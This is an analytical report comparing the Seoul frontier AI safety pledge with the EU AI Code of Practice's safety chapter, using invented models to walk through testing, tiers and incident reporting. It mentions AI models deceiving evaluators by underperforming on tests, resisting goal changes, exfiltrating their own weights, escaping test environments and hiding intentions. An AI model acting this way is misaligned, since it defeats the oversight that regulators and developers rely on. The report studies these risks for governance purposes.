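- *Loss of control*: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication and resistance to having its goals changed.
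- *Cyber offence*: the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- *Harmful manipulation*: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

To find other risks, the company starts with five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples it must draw on include discrimination, loss of privacy, "non-human welfare" and the concentration of power. It then considers what could cause each risk, including the model's abilities, its tendencies and the setting in which people use it. One listed tendency is "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in the same position would have.

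A risk stays on the list only if it meets the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. The company could therefore leave out discrimination in recruitment, because much weaker models can also cause it. It would have to explain in its Model Report how it identified the remaining risks, and the AI Office could challenge that explanation.

For each risk on the list, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. Heron might describe criminals using the model to break into a hospital's network, copy patient records and demand a ransom.

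### Testing, estimating and reducing the risk

The company collects information from outside the model, such as incident databases, forecasts and interviews with experts. It tests the model, works out how each scenario could unfold, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a rating such as "moderate" or "critical" instead of a number, so two companies could give the same rating to quite different levels of risk.

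The rules on testing are stricter. Results must be accurate in the test setting, give a good indication of what would happen outside it, and be reproducible. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could. They must also guard against deception, such as a model deliberately performing badly because it recognises a test. Suppose Heron takes over the simulated network in three out of a hundred attempts alone, but in fourteen when testers give it hacking software that any criminal could download. The company must use the second result, which means Heron has crossed its line.

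Under Measures 4.1 and 4.2, the company compares such results with its own criteria, allows a safety margin, and proceeds only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it doesn't, it can filter dangerous material out of the training data, block certain requests, or limit access to vetted users. These safeguards must withstand attempts to defeat them. For example, the engineers might block requests for attack tools, and testers would then try to get Heron to fulfill them anyway. The company counts the block as a safeguard only to the extent that it works against these attempts.

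### Outside evaluators

Under Appendix 3.5, qualified outsiders must also evaluate the model. They must not depend on the company, financially or otherwise, and must reach their conclusions free of its control. The final text keeps the third draft's terms on computing power, time and access to versions with few safeguards. Testers need those versions because they cannot tell what a model can do if it only refuses their requests.

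A company can still skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than another model, or if it searched for an evaluator and found none. The search must start early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days. The company judges who is qualified, so it could set its requirements too high for anyone to meet. But it has to justify the lack of an evaluator in the Model Report, which will be hard if its competitors found one.

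Outside testing continues after release. The company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the models' chains of thought, the text in which they reason before answering. The third draft's ban on retaliation remains, and the company cannot normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. The public sees little of the companies' own reports, so outside evaluators may become one of its better sources on a model's risks, although the company sets the criteria for choosing them.

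### Security against a defined attacker

Each company sets a "Security Goal", which names the attackers its defences should stop. According to Samwald and colleagues, the defences must at least withstand a non-state group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The group already has major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company.

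The goal must also cover insiders, including senior managers, industrial spies and AI models that try to copy their own weights out of the company. It must cover "other expected threat actors" too, given what the company's models can do. Hostile states are not named. The company decides whether to expect them, but one whose model would interest a military would struggle to justify leaving them out.

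Appendix 4 lists the defences, which include encryption, background checks on staff, isolated environments for running models and a register of every copy of the weights. A company can replace a listed defence with another that achieves the same purpose if it explains the change to the AI Office. It needs regular outside security reviews only if its own expertise is inadequate.

The security commitment doesn't apply to a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model, but the text doesn't explain how to compare models with different strengths. If a new open model beat Heron at everything except hacking, the company might call Heron inferior overall, even though Heron's hacking ability would be the reason to steal it. A recital requires the exemption to be read in light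 of the chapter's purpose, which would rule that out.

### The Model Report

In the Model Report, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and describes the foreseeable conditions under which they would stop being acceptable. The report also includes the results of all relevant tests, a description of the safeguards and their limits, any available reports from outside evaluators, and an outline of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. Smaller companies may give less detail.

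The report must also contain at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, to help the AI Office interpret the score. If Heron failed a biology test, the samples might show that it lacked the knowledge, or that it refused to answer and would be more dangerous without its safeguards.

The dates below follow Heron through the process, counting Monday to Friday as business days. The company chooses the dates for the two steps involving outside evaluators to leave enough time, and the other dates follow from deadlines in the chapter.

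| Date | Step | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Early December 2026 | The company opens a public call for outside evaluators | A call open for 20 business days is an example of an adequate search |
| 11 January 2027 | It notifies the Commission of Heron under Article 52(1) of the AI Act | The notification starts a four-week period |
| 18 January | Outside evaluators begin work | 20 business days is enough for most tests |
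| 1 February | The company confirms its framework | No later than four weeks after notification and two weeks before release |
| 8 February | The AI Office has the unredacted framework | Within five business days of confirmation |
| 15 February | The company releases Heron and provides the Model Report | By the time of release |
| 8 March | The full Model Report is due if the company sent an interim one | Up to 15 business days' delay |
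| 15 August | The company provides an updated Model Report | At least every six months for its most capable models |
| 15 February 2028 | The company assesses its framework | At least every 12 months from release |

The four-week period alone would give the company until 8 February to confirm the framework, but the planned release brings the deadline forward by a week. The framework is confirmed once the people responsible inside the company have approved it. The chapter doesn't require the AI Office to approve the framework or the Model Report, so Heron can go on sale the day the report arrives.

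If the company sends only an interim report, the AI Office may not see the full test results until three weeks after the public gets the model. The interim report must still justify the decision to release the model, and only companies that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can use this option.

The company can skip the August update if Heron hasn't changed since the last report, if a more capable model will replace it on the market within a month, or if Heron counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk identified. But some events require an update sooner, such as a serious incident or a better test that casts doubt on the earlier results. If letting Heron control a web browser would materially change what the model can do, the company must finish a new full assessment and update the report before releasing the change.

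The yearly assessment covers whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it, including any lapses and the reasons for them. The chairs dropped a separate check on adherence from the third draft but restored it in the final text. The company doesn't have to send the assessment to the AI Office automatically, so the regulator may need to ask for it.

### Similarly safe or safer models

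In May 2027 the company compresses Heron into a cheaper model, Heron Mini. To use the exemption for similarly safe or safer models, it compares Heron Mini with a "safe reference model", one risk at a time.

Heron can be the reference model because it has gone through the full assessment, the company found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has its Model Report. As in the third draft, the company must also know the reference model well, so it is hard to use a competitor's closed model.

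Heron Mini then has to meet three conditions for each risk:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the harm could happen.
2. Heron Mini scores no higher than Heron on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

If it meets them, the company doesn't need an outside evaluation for that risk or have to give outside evaluators free access after release. It must still do its own assessment of Heron Mini and explain in the Model Report why the exemption applies. If Heron later loses its status as a safe reference model, perhaps after a serious incident, the company has six months to find another reference model or complete the steps it skipped.

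The final text also keeps the exception for older reference models, but moves the cut-off from 2 May to 10 July 2025, when the Code came out. In a statement that appears in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs named OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the most advanced models on the market that day. The exception matters less each year because fewer new models in the class are as weak as those.

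The allowance for minor gains is a more lasting problem. If Heron Mini became the reference for the next model, and that model for the one after it, small gains could add up to a large one without any outside evaluation. The chapter doesn't clearly prevent this. The AI Office could do so by ruling that a model that skipped outside evaluation has not completed the "full" assessment that a reference model needs.

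### Serious incidents

A company must report a serious incident if its model was directly or indirectly involved in causing it, or if the company finds this reasonably likely. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm.

| Harm | Deadline | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Attackers use Heron to destroy equipment at a power station |
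| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or their removal by the model itself | 5 days | Criminals use Heron to steal a hospital's patient records |
| A person's death | 10 days | A patient dies after Heron recommends a fatal dose |
| Serious harm to mental or physical health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | Heron deletes a company's only copy of its designs |

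These reporting periods run from the day the company learns that its model was involved, which may be long after the event. A company could therefore delay its reports by not looking for incidents, so the chapter also requires it to check sources such as police reports, the press and social media. Companies have longer to report deaths than cyberattacks, presumably because a cyberattack may still be spreading.

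The first report covers what happened, who suffered harm, which model was involved and what the company has done or recommends. The company updates it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of the resolution. It keeps the records for at least five years. On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a form with matching fields, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

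A near miss, which could have become a serious incident but didn't, needs no report of its own. The two can be hard to tell apart, and Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) notes that the AI Act isn't entirely clear about how grave an incident must be. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident called "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company.

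OpenAI did file a report after thousands of agents that identified themselves as its systems used a German developer wiki as a noticeboard. Some also tried to exploit security flaws in the site, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Neither this case nor OpenAI's incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is as clear as a death or a ruined power station. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

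### "Appropriate" and "state of the art"

Much of the chapter depends on three terms defined in its glossary. A measure is "appropriate" if it is "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk. "Best practice" is what providers of the models the chapter covers accept as working best at a given time. The "state of the art" is the forefront of research, governance and technology, and goes beyond best practice.

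These definitions let the standard rise without anyone amending the Code. If university researchers published a method in the autumn of 2027 that doubled Heron's success rate on the simulated network, the company's old tests would no longer be state of the art. The company would have to use a method at least as good in its next full assessment. It might also have to update Heron's Model Report, because a material improvement in testing methods can be grounds for an update.

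Companies must use at least state-of-the-art methods to model and estimate risks, test models, and check whether safeguards work. The safeguards themselves need only be "appropriate", but a recital recognises that they will often have to be state of the art too, unless the company can conclusively rule out the risk with something simpler. Companies may also use an unusual method if they can show it works at least as well.

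Best practice depends on what the companies accept, so it can get worse as well as better. If they all shortened their safety tests, short tests could become best practice. The state of the art offers some protection, since it includes research by people outside the companies. It still can't guarantee a good test, because the best available method may be poor for some dangers, such as a model that hides its intentions. The safety margin is supposed to allow for that uncertainty.

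A company must be able to justify its choice of method to the AI Office on request. The chairs doubted that the AI Office had enough experts for its work. On the day the Code came out, they called for 100 staff in the Office's AI safety unit and a separate team to follow technical developments. They also wanted regular reviews of the chapter, for example every two years, with guidance from the AI Office in between.

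## The Seoul pledge and the Code compared clause by clause

The Seoul pledge has eight numbered paragraphs, and the Code's safety and security chapter is forty pages long. The chapter is more precise on most subjects, but it leaves out several things the companies promised in Seoul.

The whole chapter carries more legal weight than the pledge. The Seoul text is not legally enforceable, whereas a signatory of the Code relies on it to show compliance with Article 55 of the AI Act. A signatory that ignores a measure has to prove compliance some other way or risk a fine. CSET describes the benefit of signing as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code also follows the law. But the objectives of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

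Unlike the pledge, the chapter also gives an outside authority, the AI Office, a role in every stage. The AI Office receives the main documents, can ask for further records, and can issue guidance that signatories must follow when interpreting the chapter.

| Seoul paragraph | Matching parts of the chapter | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks across the life cycle | Measures 1.2, 2.1 and 3.1 to 3.5; Appendix 3 | Continuous assessment replaces "as appropriate" during training | Four compulsory risks and standards for tests | The AI Office sees the results and can ask for more samples |
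| II. Set thresholds | Measures 1.1 and 4.1 | Companies "will" justify their limits, not "should" | Measurable tiers based on capabilities | The AI Office reads the reasons; home governments lose their advisory role |
| III. Articulate safeguards | Commitments 5 and 6; Appendix 4 | A duty to act replaces a duty to describe | Safeguards must withstand attack | The AI Office learns the safeguards' limits |
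| IV. Stop if safeguards are not enough | Measure 4.2 | "In the extreme" disappears | Covers use too, but sets no date for a decision during development | The company decides and reports its reasons |
| V. Invest and contribute to standards | Measures 1.3 and 8.2 | No separate promise to invest or contribute | The "state of the art" sets the level | The AI Office can ask a company to justify its methods |
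| VI. Follow the commitments and assign responsibility | Measures 1.2 and 1.3; Commitment 8 | Yearly check on adherence | Named functions and types of resources | Records available on request |
| VII. Be transparent | Measures 1.4, 7.7 and 10.2 | Weaker towards the public, stronger towards the regulator | Fixed deadlines for the AI Office | The AI Office sees nearly everything |
| VIII. Explain the role of outsiders | Measures 1.1(2)(d), 7.2 and 7.4 | Similar | Different subjects, and an answer for each model | The explanation goes to the AI Office |

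### Testing, safeguards and resources

Under paragraph I of the Seoul pledge, companies assess risks before and during training only "as appropriate", while signatories of the Code assess them continuously. The Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes in its example framework, say that a model's life begins at the start of its large pre-training run, the long first phase of training.

The Code's four compulsory risks also change what companies have to test. CSET cites a review in which fewer than half of the firms reported substantive tests for abilities linked to dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. Under the Seoul pledge, a company could skip such tests if it had chosen other risks, but the Code requires them.

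Paragraph III of the Seoul pledge only requires companies to "articulate" how they will find and apply safeguards. A company that described a filter for hacking requests and then installed a poor one would comply with paragraph III, although paragraph IV might still prevent the release. Commitments 5 and 6 of the Code require the company to install safeguards that work.

The chapter is thinner on paragraph V, with no promise to invest in safety research or contribute to international standards. A recital encourages companies to advance the state of the art, but a signatory only has to keep up with it. In practice, keeping up may cost more than the Seoul promise, which set no level of spending.

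In paragraph VI of the pledge, companies promise "sufficient resources". The chapter lists four kinds (staff, money, information and computing power) but also gives no amounts. Its record-keeping duty is more useful because an investigator could later reconstruct why a signatory went ahead with a model. The signatory must keep descriptions of its evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after releasing the model, and must also keep track of its key decisions on risk.

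### Thresholds and tiers

The Seoul text let companies define thresholds in almost any terms. Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, a signatory must define tiers for each of the four compulsory risks by what the model can do. It may add other criteria, such as an estimate of the likely damage, but cannot rely on them alone. Cohere and NVIDIA, whose early frameworks had no capability thresholds, would have to write some for any model in the systemic-risk class.

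The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not have reached at least one of them. Without this rule, companies could run out of limits just as their models became most dangerous. Heron, the invented model that took over a simulated network in fourteen out of a hundred attempts, has crossed its company's only cyber tier, so the company now needs a higher one, such as taking over the network while a human team defends it.

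But the rule doesn't limit how far away the next tier may be. A tier at which Heron could shut down a continent's power grid would also satisfy it, because Heron hasn't reached that tier either. Tiers must be "appropriate", so the AI Office could object that this one is too remote to be useful, but it would have to argue the point.

A tier also works differently from a Seoul threshold. Any risk beyond a Seoul threshold is intolerable by definition unless the company adequately mitigates it. A tier only marks a level of danger, and the company explains separately which combinations of tier and safeguards it will accept. It must also justify why those combinations keep both each risk and the "overall systemic risk" acceptable. The pledge does not require companies to judge overall risk, so a developer whose model fell just short of the thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons and manipulation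 would have satisfied paragraph II. Under Measure 4.1, the developer must also consider whether the three dangers together are too great.

Measure 4.1 also requires a safety margin. Suppose Heron had succeeded in eight out of a hundred attempts, which is below the one-in-ten line. Luck affects such a result, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 15%, so Heron's true success rate could well be above the line. The whole interval stays below 10% only if Heron succeeds four times or fewer, so a company that allowed for this error would treat five successes as crossing the line.

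Besides chance error, the margin must allow for testers who missed a better method, abilities that improve after the test, and attackers who get round the safeguards. The chapter doesn't specify how large the margin should be. Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer in October 2024 over the same question.

The company still decides where to set the tier. CSET stresses that it must do so in advance, but this offers limited protection because companies may update their frameworks. Heron's developer could test the model in January, raise the tier and confirm the revised framework on 1 February for a release on 15 February. However, it would have to record how and why it raised the tier, and the AI Office would receive that record before the release.

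### The stop clause

Under Measure 4.2, signatories proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. The measure drops the Seoul pledge's phrase "in the extreme" and its reference to processes that companies "intend to follow". It also covers use, which the glossary defines as use by the signatory or anyone else.

The duty starts earlier under the Code than under the Seoul pledge. A company must act as soon as it can reasonably foresee that a risk will stop being acceptable. If a model's success rate on the simulated network doubled from 2% to 4% to 8% over three monthly tests, the company couldn't simply wait for the fourth.

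This is a stronger promise than paragraph IV, but it leaves gaps in what the company should do. Most of the specific responses it lists concern the market, such as keeping the model off sale, restricting it, withdrawing it or recalling it. It also lists adding safeguards and reassessing the risks. It doesn't list pausing a training run, switching off a model that engineers already use, or deleting its weights. The general rule still forbids the company to carry on, which implies a pause in training, but the company has to work out what that pause involves. Adding safeguards often means training the model further, so the ban on development cannot be total.

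The timing during development is also unclear. A signatory must complete a full assessment and decide whether the risks are acceptable at least before it places the model on the market. Until then, it can limit itself to lighter tests at points it chooses, and these need not meet the chapter's standards for rigorous evaluation. A signatory may not keep developing a model with unacceptable risks, but it has no fixed date during development by which it must decide whether the risks are acceptable.

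The Commission's guidelines could help close this gap. The passage METR quotes provides for more thorough measures at regular intervals and before "key decisions" in a model's life. If the AI Office treated a tenfold increase in training compute as a key decision, it could expect a proper assessment before the increase.

In the Seoul text, companies also pledged to give up a model if no safeguard could make its risks tolerable. Measure 4.2 of the Code does not require this. The company can keep adding safeguards and reassessing, but may not proceed in the meantime. After enough rounds, it could accept an assessment because it gives a passing result, whether or not the assessment is right.

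### Who outside the company has a say

In Seoul, companies agreed that they should align their thresholds with relevant international agreements and define them with input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate". The chapter has no equivalent, so a signatory can set its tiers without consulting anyone.

The Code's nearest provision is point (2)(d) of Measure 1.1, which requires a company to describe in its framework whether input from outsiders, including governments, influences its decisions to go ahead with a model, and how. If outsiders have no influence, the company can say so in one sentence. The provision covers the final decision rather than the limits on which it is based. A company that consulted the US government about every release but set its cyber risk tier alone would have to describe only the consultation.

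Paragraph VIII is a closer match for this provision, since it too commits companies only to explaining what part outsiders play, "if at all". But it covers different subjects, namely how outsiders help to assess risks, judge the framework and check whether the company follows it. Unlike paragraph VIII, the chapter also requires the company to describe in each Model Report how it decided to proceed with that model and whether outside advice informed the decision. A company that had a general policy of consulting experts but never used it would therefore have to say so in every report.

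Public bodies help to decide which risks a company considers. Under the Code, a signatory looking for risks must take account of relevant information from the AI Office, the independent scientists who advise it, and other bodies the AI Office endorses for this purpose, such as the international network of AI safety institutes. This information may lead the company to add a risk to its list, but it doesn't determine how much of that risk the company accepts. Under the Seoul pledge, each company chose whose information to trust.

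Home governments keep only the power to limit what the AI Office reads. Signatories provide unredacted Model Reports, except where national security laws that apply to them require redactions. If the US government classified the results of testing a model for nuclear weapons risks, an American company could lawfully omit them, and the AI Office would have to judge the model without them.

### Publication

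Paragraph VII of the Seoul pledge commits companies to being publicly open about how they carry it out, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. Measure 10.2 of the Code instead requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A company need not publish a summary of its framework if all its models count as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model.

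The commercial exception is also broader in the Code. The third draft copied the Seoul test, but the final text drops the weighing of harm against benefit and lets companies remove material "to protect sensitive commercial information". Suppose Heron's developer considers the name of a cloud supplier and the model's success rate on a hacking test sensitive. Under the pledge, it could probably keep the supplier secret but would struggle to justify withholding the success rate, which hospitals and banks could use to plan their defences. Under the Code, it could leave out both. CSET concludes that the limits on disclosure significantly reduce public scrutiny.

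The Code gives the public less information than the Seoul commitments do, but gives the AI Office more. In Seoul, companies agreed that they "should" share further details with trusted actors as appropriate, while under the Code they "will" give the AI Office their complete frameworks and Model Reports by fixed dates.

Neither text gives authorities much information before training begins. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, read paragraphs I and VII together and listed what companies could disclose before a large training run, including its start and end dates, the expected compute and capabilities, where the computers are, and who will test the model. Belfield argued that sharing this information would take companies little effort because they already have it, and that early notice would help testers and cyber-defence agencies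 prepare.

The chapter gives the AI Office part of this. Frameworks forecast future capabilities and list the points during training at which the company will run tests, and each Model Report outlines the next six months of development. The chapter doesn't require the dates or location of a training run. Paragraph VII could cover everything on Belfield's list but is too loose to require any particular item.

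### What the Code adds

Several duties in the chapter have no counterpart in the pledge's numbered paragraphs:

- *Incident deadlines.* Companies report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.
- *Forecasts.* Companies estimate when they will reach the next tier for each risk. Paragraph II asks only how close an existing model is to a threshold. Signatories may draw on forecasts they have made jointly with other providers, which would give the AI Office a benchmark for spotting an unusually relaxed estimate.
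- *Access for outside evaluators.* Independent testers continue to have free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not train its models on their tests without permission. If it did, later models might pass because they had seen the questions.
- *Protection against retaliation.* Companies may not take legal or technical action against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. The evaluators must meet conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the service and not using their findings as a threat.

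Employees get weaker protection than evaluators because the chapter has no separate duty not to retaliate against employees. The chairs recognised the limits of existing legal protection. In their July 2025 statement, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they asked the AI Office to set up its own whistleblower channel, with anonymous reporting and rules on response times.

### What narrows or disappears

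The pledge covers a company's frontier models wherever it sells them. The Code helps companies comply with a law about models on the EU market, so it doesn't cover a model that a Chinese signatory of the pledge offers only in China. The law's definition of systemic risk also requires a significant impact on the EU market, whereas a severe risk under the pledge can threaten people anywhere. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that no Chinese signatory had produced a framework under the pledge by November 2025, so the Code's narrower scope makes less difference in practice than in law.

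According to CSET, whether the chapter has a global effect depends on how companies receive the Code. The cost of training the most advanced models makes a global effect more likely, because a company is unlikely to build separate versions just to avoid the AI Act in some places. But signing is voluntary, and companies that comply in other ways could limit the chapter's role as a global standard. The cost argument is stronger for tests and training methods, which come with the model wherever the company sells it, than for safeguards that a company can switch on by country. For example, Heron's developer could filter hacking requests from Paris but not from São Paulo.

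The pledge's eight best practices survive unevenly.

| Best practice in the pledge | Closest provision in the chapter |
|---|---|
| Internal and external red-teaming | Rigorous evaluations by the company and, with exceptions, by outsiders |
| Information sharing | A recital on the advantages of cooperation |
| Cybersecurity and protection against insiders | A commitment and a detailed appendix |
| Rewards for outsiders who find flaws | Bug bounties for publicly accessible systems, as appropriate |
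| Marking AI-generated sound and images | No separate duty, though Article 50 of the AI Act covers it |
| Public reports on capabilities and limits | Summaries of Model Reports, where necessary |
| Research on risks to society | Support for outside research, as an optional way to monitor a model |
| AI for the world's greatest challenges | None |

The last omission is easy to defend, since a promise to help cure cancer would be out of place in a chapter on risk management. Information sharing matters more, because if one company discovered a way to trick most models into giving attack instructions, others would want to know quickly. The chapter encourages companies to cooperate but doesn't require the company that made the discovery to tell the others.

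### A dangerous model that stays inside the company

Suppose an American signatory trains a model called Kestrel with ten times the AI Act's compute threshold for systemic-risk models. Kestrel finds security flaws faster than any human team and sometimes escapes its test environment. No safeguard reliably prevents this. The company never sells Kestrel, but its engineers in California use it to write code for the next generation of models.

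The pledge applies whether or not the company sells the model. If the risk exceeds the company's threshold, paragraph IV forbids further development. The pledge doesn't define "deploy", so it's unclear whether the engineers may go on using the finished model. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies the safety of advanced AI, uses "internal deployment" for models available only within the company that developed them. Under that usage, internal use counts as deployment, so the engineers would have to stop using the model.

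Measure 4.2 removes this doubt because it covers the company's own use. But the Code may not apply to Kestrel. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, the duties of model providers begin when a model is placed on the market. The recital also exempts a company's own model if it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Mishcon de Reya's copy of the recital also contains two statements that support opposite conclusions. One is that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties, and the other is that the definition should not cover models used solely for research, development and prototyping before release.

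The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that a provider places its model on the market when it builds the model into its own AI system and puts that system into service. It also says that the exemption for internal processes doesn't cover models with systemic risk. An in-house coding assistant could be such a system. But under the AI Act, a company's own use counts as putting a system into service only if it happens in the EU, and Kestrel's users are in California.

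*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) considers other ways the law might apply, including through the use of a system's output in the Union, and sets out two obstacles. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is released. Kestrel's company would say that writing code for new models is research and development. Autonomous AI research therefore has one of the strongest claims to exemption, although Apollo Research regards it as one of the most consequential and potentially worrying uses of an internal model.

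The company's position changes if it later sells Kestrel or a version built from the same pre-training run. The Commission's guidelines treat Kestrel and that version as one model whose lifecycle began with the run, so the period the company must assess includes the months of internal use. The company would have to describe in the Model Report how it had used Kestrel to develop other models. But the report is due only at release, when the riskiest internal use might already be over. METR's example framework includes earlier tests, before a model runs significant internal operations.

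If Kestrel never leaves the company, the pledge is the safer basis for saying that the company should stop, although nobody can enforce the pledge. The Code's rule is clearer, but the company has a serious argument that the rule doesn't apply.

### A rival with an equally dangerous model

Another signatory develops a model, Osprey, that takes over the simulated network in 40 out of 100 attempts. The company's framework allows no more than 20, even with its best safeguards in place. A rival already sells a model that succeeds just as often and has weaker safeguards. May the company release Osprey?

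Paragraph IV makes no exception for competitors, although a company could argue for one based on the word "adequately" in the Seoul definition of a threshold.

The chapter has no general exception either. The rules on similarly safe models don't provide one, because a company that uses them must still decide whether the risks are acceptable. The rival's model would also be a poor reference model, since by the company's own standard it is at least as dangerous as Osprey.

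The company's best argument rests on the phrase "systemic risks stemming from the model". Criminals can already buy the rival's model, so the company could say that little extra risk stems from Osprey. The definition of cyber risk partly supports this, because it includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers, and a second tool of the same quality may lower them very little. The chapter also lists market analysis of other models' capabilities among the information a company can gather about a risk.

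The opposing reading is more natural. If a gang uses Osprey to shut down a hospital, the harm stems from Osprey even if the gang could have used something else. Measure 4.1 also requires tiers based on what the model itself can do, and Osprey's forty successes don't depend on what the rival sells. A recital tells companies to interpret the chapter in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, which favours this reading. But the chapter doesn't expressly rule out the first argument, and a company could write it into its framework in advance, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done in theirs.

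The company would then have to justify to the AI Office why a risk it normally rejects becomes acceptable when a competitor takes it first. The AI Office can also act against the competitor if it sells its model in Europe. Under the pledge, careful companies could lose customers to careless ones, whereas a regulator can in principle hold both to the same law. That doesn't help if the competitor sells only outside Europe, and a regulator can't recall a model whose weights are already on thousands of computers.

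### Hardened or diluted

Taken as a whole, the chapter strongly supports the view that the Seoul promise became more binding. On a literal reading of the pledge's preamble, a company could weaken even the stop clause if it publicly explained why. A signatory of the Code cannot change Measure 4.2, although it can rewrite its own framework.

Under the pledge, critics had to find evidence that a company had broken its word, but the Code requires the company to explain to an authority, before or soon after each release, why the risks are acceptable. The Code also requires companies to carry out measures that the pledge often only asked them to describe.

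The argument that the chapter dilutes the pledge starts from the fact that each signatory still chooses its own tiers, safety margin and acceptable level of risk. The chapter's added detail mainly regulates how companies make and record those choices, so a company with very high tiers could follow every step and still release a dangerous model. The pledge had the same weakness, but under it companies owed the public an explanation and were supposed to consult governments about their thresholds.

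The Code's stop clause is stricter than the pledge's. Both let the company set the limit, but the Code is stricter about what must happen once the limit is reached. The Code seems weaker on publication, because Measure 10.2 allows companies to publish only summaries. When Anthropic left its new exception for competitors out of its changelog in October 2024, anyone could find the omission by comparing the two versions of its policy. If Anthropic had published just summaries, only an official at the AI Office could have noticed.

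## Who signed the Code and what a signature does, July 2025 to July 2026

Nine of the twenty companies that made the Seoul pledge have signed the Code's safety and security chapter. They include most of the best-known Western developers, but not Meta. Signing is a limited commitment, because a company can withdraw at any time and breaking one of the Code's measures does not in itself break the law. A company that refuses to sign must still meet its duties under the AI Act.

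### Who is on the list

The Commission published the first names on 1 August 2025, 26 of them according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By April 2026 the Commission listed 28 companies that had signed the whole Code. By 1 August 2026 eight small firms were no longer on the list and one had joined, which left 21. The same 21 were listed in September. The list gives no reasons. The firms may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have removed some that don't provide general-purpose models. None of the eight had made the Seoul pledge.

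The table sets the European Commission's list of September 2026 against the twenty Seoul signatories.

| Position on the Code | Seoul signatories | Number | Had published a safety framework by March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed in full | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 8 | All except IBM and Mistral AI |
| Signed the safety chapter only | xAI | 1 | Yes, as a draft |
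| Declined | Meta | 1 | Yes |
| Not on the list | 01.ai, G42, Inflection AI, Magic, MiniMax, Naver, NVIDIA, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | 10 | G42, Magic, Naver and NVIDIA |

IBM and Mistral AI missed the Seoul pledge's deadline for publishing a safety framework but later signed the Code. Meta, which had met the deadline, refused to sign. If Mistral AI has a model in the systemic-risk class, it must now write the framework it never published, though it may only have to show it to the AI Office.

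The other 13 full signatories did not join the Seoul pledge, and many of them may have no model that the safety chapter covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that neither develops nor plans such a model may still sign the chapter if it names the models it will apply the measures to. The number of signatories is therefore a poor measure of how many frontier developers follow the chapter.

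The ten Seoul signatories missing from the list did not necessarily refuse to sign. A company needs the chapter only if it offers a systemic-risk model in the EU, and several of the ten probably don't offer one. Samsung's framework, for example, covers on-device AI, or models small enough to run on a phone.

TechInformed noted that no China-based company was on the early list of signatories, and Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai have not joined since. If one of them offers a model above the compute threshold in Europe, the AI Act applies in full, even if the model is free to download. In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) explains that a free and open-source licence exempts providers from some paperwork only if their model does not pose systemic risk.

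A company in that position would have to tell the AI Office how it intends to comply without the Code. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describe a confidential platform for these reports. The public therefore can't easily tell a company that complies in its own way from one that has no model in scope or one that ignores the law.

### Meta's refusal and xAI's partial signature

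Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out, that it would not sign. *AI Act*, an account of the dispute by the French law firm UGGC Avocats, calls the refusal categorical. According to TechInformed, Meta considered the Code too restrictive and said it set Europe "down the wrong path".

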